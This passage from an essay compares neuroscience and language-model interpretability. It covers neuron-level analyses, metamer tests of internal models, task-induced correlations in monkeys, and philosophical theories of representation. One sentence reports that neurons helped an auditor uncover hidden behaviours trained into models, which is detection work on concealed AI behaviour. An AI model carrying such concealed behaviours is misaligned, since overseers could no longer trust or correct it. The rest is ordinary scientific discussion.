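Cammarata thinks many apparent mixtures come from gradual growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final examples might think the neuron detected two unrelated things. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts and what one considers a single thing.

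Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they examined what neurons add to a network's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active for a question about password-cracking software and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, since the software is called John the Ripper. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention "John".

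What activates a unit and what it contributes can suggest different variables, much as a V1 neuron's receptive field differs from its projective field. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once no more than about 1% of the time. This result doesn't show how often a neuron contributes different concepts on different occasions. They also found that changing a model's answer to a factual question usually required changing many neurons, so a variable can be spread over several neurons even if each is readable.

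In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the neural activity matters in a "mixture of experts" model, a network that passes each token through only some of its parts. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in those parts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons were also 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activated a neuron from random text. This is an easy test, because random text would seldom expose a description that was somewhat too broad.

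The first result may depend partly on the choice of model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because larger models have many more neurons. Even if each neuron had one clear role, explaining a single prediction would involve far more neurons in the largest model than in the smallest.

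Results with neurons also fit the distinction between known and unknown concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and effects, without labelled examples, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons usually detected it better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

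### Inputs that should produce the same activity

Neuroscientists have no complete record of a brain's activity to give to an SAE, but they have the same difficulty choosing z. Lengyel and colleagues describe two unknowns: the brain's internal model, which determines the latent variables, and how the posterior over those variables maps onto neural activity. Most studies have assumed an internal model and tested the mapping, so their results depend on the model they assumed, as they did for contrast in V1.

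Lengyel and colleagues propose first identifying the internal model with metamers (stimuli that should produce the same posterior), as described earlier for image patches. In another example, neurons represent how fast an object moves relative to its surroundings. An object moving right at 5 cm per second against a background moving right at 2 should then produce the same response as one moving right at 3 against a still background. A neuron that represented the object's own speed would respond differently to the two.

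Recordings from a test like this can sometimes resolve the rotation problem by distinguishing two models that the images alone could not separate. In the example with patches (2, 0) and (0, 1), the first latent variable depends only on the first pixel, so its neuron should respond equally to the images (1, 0) and (1, 1). In the rotated model, both latent variables depend on both pixels, so each neuron should respond differently to the two images.

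This works only if the researcher knows which neurons carry which latent variable. If the posterior is spread over the whole population in an unknown way, the researcher has to compare joint posteriors over all the latent variables. Two images that share a joint posterior under one model also share one under the other, so the comparison can't distinguish the two models.

Even when stimuli do not match exactly, researchers can calculate how much the posteriors for each pair differ and check whether the neural responses differ by corresponding amounts. Shai and colleagues similarly compared distances between beliefs with distances in a transformer's activity.

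Once an internal model has passed the first test, a second tests how neurons encode its posteriors. Suppose that the posterior for an ambiguous stimulus is an equal mixture of the posteriors for two clear ones, and that a neuron fires at 10 Hz for one clear stimulus and 20 Hz for the other. Neural sampling predicts that the neuron's responses to the ambiguous stimulus will be an equal mixture of its responses to the clear ones. Distributed distributional codes predict only that the average will be 15 Hz, and probabilistic population codes predict neither. So far, Lengyel and colleagues have demonstrated both tests in simulations.

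The obstacle for language models is that nobody can yet calculate which texts should produce the same posterior in a model trained on ordinary language. The snippets that Tian and colleagues generated are a rough substitute, since each should activate the same feature as the originals. But a language model wrote the snippets and people judged their similarity, so the test compares the feature with a human idea of similarity, which may not match the network's own.

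## Is there one right answer about what activity represents?

A sceptic could turn the doubts about the experimenter's variable, s, into a general argument:

1. Activity represents a variable only if the system uses the activity as standing for that variable.
2. Learning settled how the system uses the activity before the experiment began.
3. The stimulus parameter s played no part in that learning.
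4. So the activity does not represent s.

Haefner and colleagues accept something close to the first premise. They hold that the brain has to use a representation in some way, so they don't count signals in the retina as representing probabilities about objects just because anyone who knows Bayes' rule can calculate those probabilities from them. They also require the brain's later computations to treat the activity as if it carried the probabilities that a theory assigns to it.

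Not every neuroscientist means this much by "represents". Pohl and colleagues cite 2023 research in which neuroscientists reported being very unsure which findings count as evidence of representation. Someone who takes "represents" to mean "carries information about" can reject the first premise, and the argument then fails. But in that sense, V1 also represents a morph between two arbitrary pictures.

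The words "as standing for" are also needed. *Neural coding* (Brette, 2019) discusses the example of heart cells, which fire faster when an animal runs faster. The body uses their firing to pump blood, yet it seems wrong to say that the cells encode running speed.

The second and third premises are plausible for a monkey seeing its first grating. They are less plausible for a rat's location, because rats had to find their way around long before experimenters tracked them. A variable can also shape learning without labels or rewards. Othello-GPT was never shown the board, but the state of the board determined which moves were legal and so influenced what the network learned.

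### Training that adds the task to the internal model

Neuroscientists often record from animals trained for weeks to report s, and this training may put s into the internal model. Haefner, Berkes and Fiser (2018), in *The implications of perception as probabilistic inference for correlated neural variability*, worked out how that would affect V1. In their task, the experimenter picks one of two gratings, oriented 90° apart, at random and adds noise to it, and the animal decides which grating the image contains.

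The animal's internal model has the correct answer at the top. The answer makes some gratings more likely than others, and each grating makes some patches more intense. The patches, z, add up to the image, as in sparse coding, and V1 neurons sample their intensities. Because the animal has to learn from rewards which gratings go with which answer, it remains somewhat uncertain about the angles:

p(grating at angle φ | answer k) ∝ exp(κ cos 2(φ − ψₖ))

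Here ψₖ is the angle for which the experimenter rewards answer k, and κ measures how precisely the animal knows the task. The table shows how likely other gratings are, compared with a grating at the rewarded angle:

| κ | 45° away | 90° away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 |

When κ is 0, the animal does not know which orientations matter. As κ grows without limit, only the rewarded orientation remains possible, and the internal model becomes identical to the experimenter's.

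Another parameter, δ, sets how much a grating raises the expected intensity of the patches. With the values used in most simulations, one grating raises the expected intensity of a patch at the same angle from 1 to about 1.32 and barely changes that of a perpendicular patch. If δ is 0, the task does not influence V1.

The third premise is false for a well-trained animal of this kind, because its internal model now includes orientation. But the conclusion could still be true of V1, because orientation enters the model above the patches. V1 neurons continue to represent patches, and training changes only which patches the brain expects.

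### Correlations that should grow with learning

These expectations should affect how neurons vary together. Suppose the screen shows pure noise, and the animal's belief leans towards "vertical" on half the trials and "horizontal" on the others. Leaning towards vertical adds one spike to every neuron that prefers vertical and removes one from every neuron that prefers horizontal, and leaning towards horizontal does the reverse. If each of these neurons also has independent fluctuations with a variance of 9, its total variance is 10. Two neurons that prefer vertical then have a correlation of 0.1, while a neuron that prefers vertical and one that prefers horizontal have a correlation of −0.1. A neuron that prefers 45° is not correlated with either.

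A plot of the correlation for every pair of preferred orientations therefore has two peaks and two troughs, whose positions depend on the task. Haefner, Berkes and Fiser predict that this pattern will strengthen as the animal learns. They also predict three peaks for a task with three answers, and a single peak if the animal only has to detect one grating.

*Task-induced neural covariability as a signature of approximate Bayesian learning and inference* (2022) generalises the prediction to fine judgements, such as whether a grating is tilted slightly clockwise or anticlockwise. Once an animal has learned the task, its expectation for a clockwise trial should equal the average of the posteriors it formed on earlier clockwise trials. Leaning towards "clockwise" therefore changes the posterior over z in almost the same way as tilting the grating slightly clockwise. For two neurons, i and j,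 the result is:

added covariance ≈ constant × variance of the belief × slopeᵢ × slopeⱼ

A neuron's slope is the change in its average firing for a small change in s. The derivation assumes that the animal has fully learned the task and that the stimuli differ only slightly. When noise is high, the derivation also requires a code in which mixing two posteriors mixes the corresponding firing rates. Simple sampling codes and distributed distributional codes meet this condition, but the original population codes do not.

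The usual view of learning instead predicts that practice should reduce fluctuations that look just like a change in the stimulus, because they limit how much information a later area can get by averaging over neurons. Measuring the correlations can therefore test whether knowledge of the task reaches sensory neurons, but it cannot identify z, because the derivation holds whatever z is.

### Recordings from trained monkeys

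*Task-induced neural covariability* reviews two experiments in which monkeys performed different tasks while seeing the same stimuli. In MT, correlations between neurons changed in roughly the predicted way when monkeys switched tasks from trial to trial, but the experimenters had matched the tasks to the recorded neurons, so they saw only a small part of the pattern. In V1, the task-dependent part of the correlations was itself correlated (0.61) with the product of the neurons' sensitivities, but those monkeys retrained for a long time between tasks, which could have changed the signals reaching V1 from the eyes.

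Lange and colleagues also looked for such changes in their V1 experiment, in which monkeys switched between two orientation tasks from trial to trial. They found no significant change in how the neurons varied together.

The most direct test of learning comes from Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*. They recorded from V4, a later visual area, while two monkeys each learned two orientation tasks over several weeks. They estimated how much information the neurons' joint activity carried about the stimulus, then repeated the estimate after shuffling the trials to destroy the correlations:

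redundancy = information after shuffling − actual information

For example, if two similar neurons each carry one unit of information and fluctuate independently, together they carry two units. If their fluctuations have a correlation of 0.25, they carry 2/1.25 = 1.6 units, so the redundancy is 0.4 units.

Redundancy rose in all four cases. On average, the redundant share of each neuron's information went from about zero early in training to 50%. The recorded neurons also carried more information in three of the four cases. This suggests that the neurons had begun to share information, as the Bayesian account predicts, and that the correlations had not simply made the population less informative.

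Redundancy did not rise consistently when the same monkeys looked at similar images without having to judge them, so permanent changes in the wiring from the eyes are an unlikely explanation. The result is consistent with signals from decision areas, although connections within V4 might also spread information between neurons.

One result did not fit the simple model. Neurons that were more sensitive to orientation during the task had higher redundancy, but this difference nearly disappeared when Liu and colleagues measured sensitivity during passive viewing. In simulations, they could explain this by assuming that the task the monkeys had learned differed from the real one by as little as 20°.

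One monkey seems to have learned a different task. It was supposed to distinguish 45° from 135°, but its choices depended mostly on whether 135° was present. Training on s had produced a variable that was slightly different from s but good enough to earn rewards. Correlations might reveal such differences, since a detection task should produce one peak. *Task-induced neural covariability* demonstrates a similar idea with simulated neurons that received a cue about the current task, which was right 80% of the time. The main patterns of correlation reflected beliefs about both tasks, including the one the cue had made unlikely.

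### Content from the internal model or from use

People who accept all these results can still disagree about what determines the content of V1's activity. Haefner, Berkes and Fiser hold that the internal model determines it. On their account, V1 neurons carry beliefs about patches, and a later area uses those beliefs to judge orientation.

Pitkow and Angelaki (2017), in *How the Brain Might Work*, identify the quantities of interest in perception with "the things we can act upon". Someone reaching for a mug, for example, needs to know which way the handle points, and to find the handle the brain has to separate out the effects of shadows on the image. This view favours orientation as what the activity represents when a monkey's reward depends on orientation. However, Pitkow and Angelaki are wary of such experiments because animals with long training on unnatural tasks may not show how the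 brain normally works.

What neural activity represents may depend on which part of the brain is using it, so we may not have to choose between the stimulus and the latent variable. Shivkumar and colleagues showed that the same V1 activity can encode both patches and orientation. It would represent patches if neighbouring V1 neurons use it to work out which patches best explain the image, and orientation if a decision area adds it up to choose between two angles.

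### Whether the brain infers everything all the time

If content depends on what a task requires, the brain may not have a fixed list of latent variables. Haefner and colleagues describe a dispute over whether the brain constantly infers all its latent variables or infers only those needed for the current task. Koblinger and colleagues reviewed this dispute in 2021.

Haefner, Berkes and Fiser argue for constant inference because, outside the laboratory, nobody specifies the relevant variables in advance, and there are usually many. They add that intermediate variables can make it easier to infer the ones that matter, and that a variable with no use today may become useful later. But inferring a variable that never affects what an animal does seems wasteful.

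The redundancy largely depended on performing the task, which could mean either that the brain infers only on demand or that it always infers but has different expectations during passive viewing. In passive viewing, the choice targets were missing and the monkey had nothing to decide, so a brain with a good internal model would stop expecting one of two orientations. Liu and colleagues leave the question open.

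Recordings under anaesthesia give some support to the idea that the brain is always performing inference. Festa and colleagues found that variability dropped for larger images in anaesthetised macaques, as they had predicted. If this drop reflects inference, the brain was performing it without a task. Patches might therefore be permanent variables, while the orientation needed for a laboratory task is temporary.

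### The frog and the fly

Specifying who uses a signal still leaves a choice about what it represents, which philosophers often illustrate with frogs. In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that some fibres in a frog's optic nerve respond strongly when a small dark object moves through part of the frog's field of view. Frogs snap at such objects, which are usually insects, but they will also snap at a small dark pellet.

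Light reflected from a fly forms an image on a frog's retina, the optic nerve fires and the frog snaps. The firing could represent the fly, food, a small dark moving thing or a small dark patch moving across the retina. All of these are usually present together.

One family of theories explains representation in terms of information. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's early version, a signal carries the information that there is a fly only if it guarantees that there is a fly. Pellets also cause the firing, so the firing never carried that information, and it is hard to see how the frog could ever be mistaken. A looser version would choose the variable about which the signal is most informative. But the signal depends on the fly only through the retinal image, so it can't be more informative about the fly than about the image. This version would therefore select the input, o, over anything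 in the world.

In theories based on function, what a signal represents depends on what it is for. Ruth Millikan looks at the systems that use the signal. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they caught something nutritious, so the signal means "frog food", and a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake. Karen Neander looks at what the visual system evolved to detect, and concludes that the signal means something like "small, dark and moving". On her account, the frog sees the pellet correctly, even though eating it does the frog no good.

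Jerry Fodor objected that evolution cannot settle whether the frog's nerve activity represents flies or small dark moving things. If nearly all the small dark moving things in the ancestral frogs' environment were flies, a mechanism for catching either would have worked equally well. An experimenter can now test flies and pellets separately to learn what makes the nerve fire, but the frog's ancestors rarely encountered small dark moving things that weren't flies. The same difficulty arises for a probe trained only on conversations in which the true answer is also the rewarded one.

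An account based on internal models can rule out some of the candidates. A fly 1 cm long spans about 5.7° of the frog's view from 10 cm away and 2.9° from 20 cm. If some later activity in the frog's brain stayed the same at both distances, but changed for a larger fly whose image was the same size, it would track the fly's actual size rather than the size of its image. But if nothing in the frog's brain distinguishes flies from pellets, its internal model has no separate variable for flies. That would support Neander's answer, though Millikan could still reply that the food explains why the frog has such a model.

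### Brette's case against neural codes

In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018), Romain Brette argues that coding is the wrong concept for explaining how the brain produces perception and behaviour. Citing the frog experiment, he says that describing the retina as a code for images leaves out its part in the frog's reactions.

In Morse code, the sender and receiver agree on which dots and dashes stand for which letters. In an example from Brette, an experimenter reconstructs the angle of a bar from neural activity. The activity is then a code for the experimenter's description of the bar, to which the brain has no separate access. The brain also does not literally decode its activity. Decoding would mean turning spikes back into angles, but the brain turns spikes into more spikes and eventually movement. If we imagine something inside the brain that reads the code, we have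 to explain how that reader understands it.

According to Brette's *Rate vs. timing (XIV) The neural "code"*, neurons have a code for orientation only if the code doesn't depend on other properties, such as contrast. Single V1 neurons fail this test, though a whole population might pass.

Barack and Jaegle (2019) reply that Brette misdescribes the causal claims involved. They defend coding as one of many legitimate ways to understand a system by breaking it into parts, and they think this kind of analysis is essential for building models of the brain.

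Brette's objection is convincing against inferring what the brain reads directly from a tuning curve for s. It also threatens claims about z, because a theorist chooses the internal model and might impose it on the animal. But such claims do not need an inner reader. They require only that the next stage of processing change as the proposed content predicts, which researchers can test by altering the activity. When Nanda and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's activity to change a disc on the board, the predicted moves changed to suit the new board, and no part of the network had to translate the activity back into a board. This is close to Brette's own proposal in *Neural coding*, which keeps the idea of representation but proposes to explain it through processes with certain properties instead of through codes.

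### Networks that nobody trained to model their input

A Bayesian internal model describes how latent variables produce inputs. Many artificial networks learn only to turn inputs into outputs, such as photographs into labels. A critic could object that these networks don't model what caused the photograph, so they have no latent variables for their activity to represent.

For networks that predict, we can define the variables by treating two histories as equivalent if they warrant the same predictions about everything that follows. This definition fits the belief states that Shai and colleagues found in transformers, but it doesn't determine which hidden causes to name when different machines produce the same sequences.

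For other networks, we can look at how the network uses its activity. Suppose a network receives pictures of two digits and learns to report whether their sum is odd. The task requires only whether each digit is odd or even. A researcher could replace the activity that represents the first digit with activity recorded for a different digit. Replacing a 3 with a 7 should leave the answer unchanged, while replacing a 3 with a 4 should reverse it. If both predictions hold for all the digits, "odd or even" is a variable that the network uses, even though it has no model of how digits produce pictures. A probe might still be able to read the exact digit from the same activity.

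This reply widens the meaning of "latent variable" from a variable that explains the input to one that the output depends on. The same variable may often do both. Haefner and colleagues note that flexible networks could learn to compute with probabilities just from experience with natural tasks, because performing well requires accounting for uncertainty.

The third premise of the sceptic's argument is false when developers train a network on the same labels that a researcher later probes for, because s determined which outputs counted as correct. But the network may still have learned something that merely accompanies the label, as the monkey did when it looked for 135°.

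Untrained networks show why the first two premises belong together. Activity in one layer of a random network affects the next layer, so the network uses that activity in a purely causal sense, but no learning has given that effect a purpose. If causal influence were enough to count as use, a random network would represent every variable that happened to affect its output. Requiring that learning or evolution has shaped the use avoids this result. It also gives a reason to compare a trained network with an untrained one, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT.
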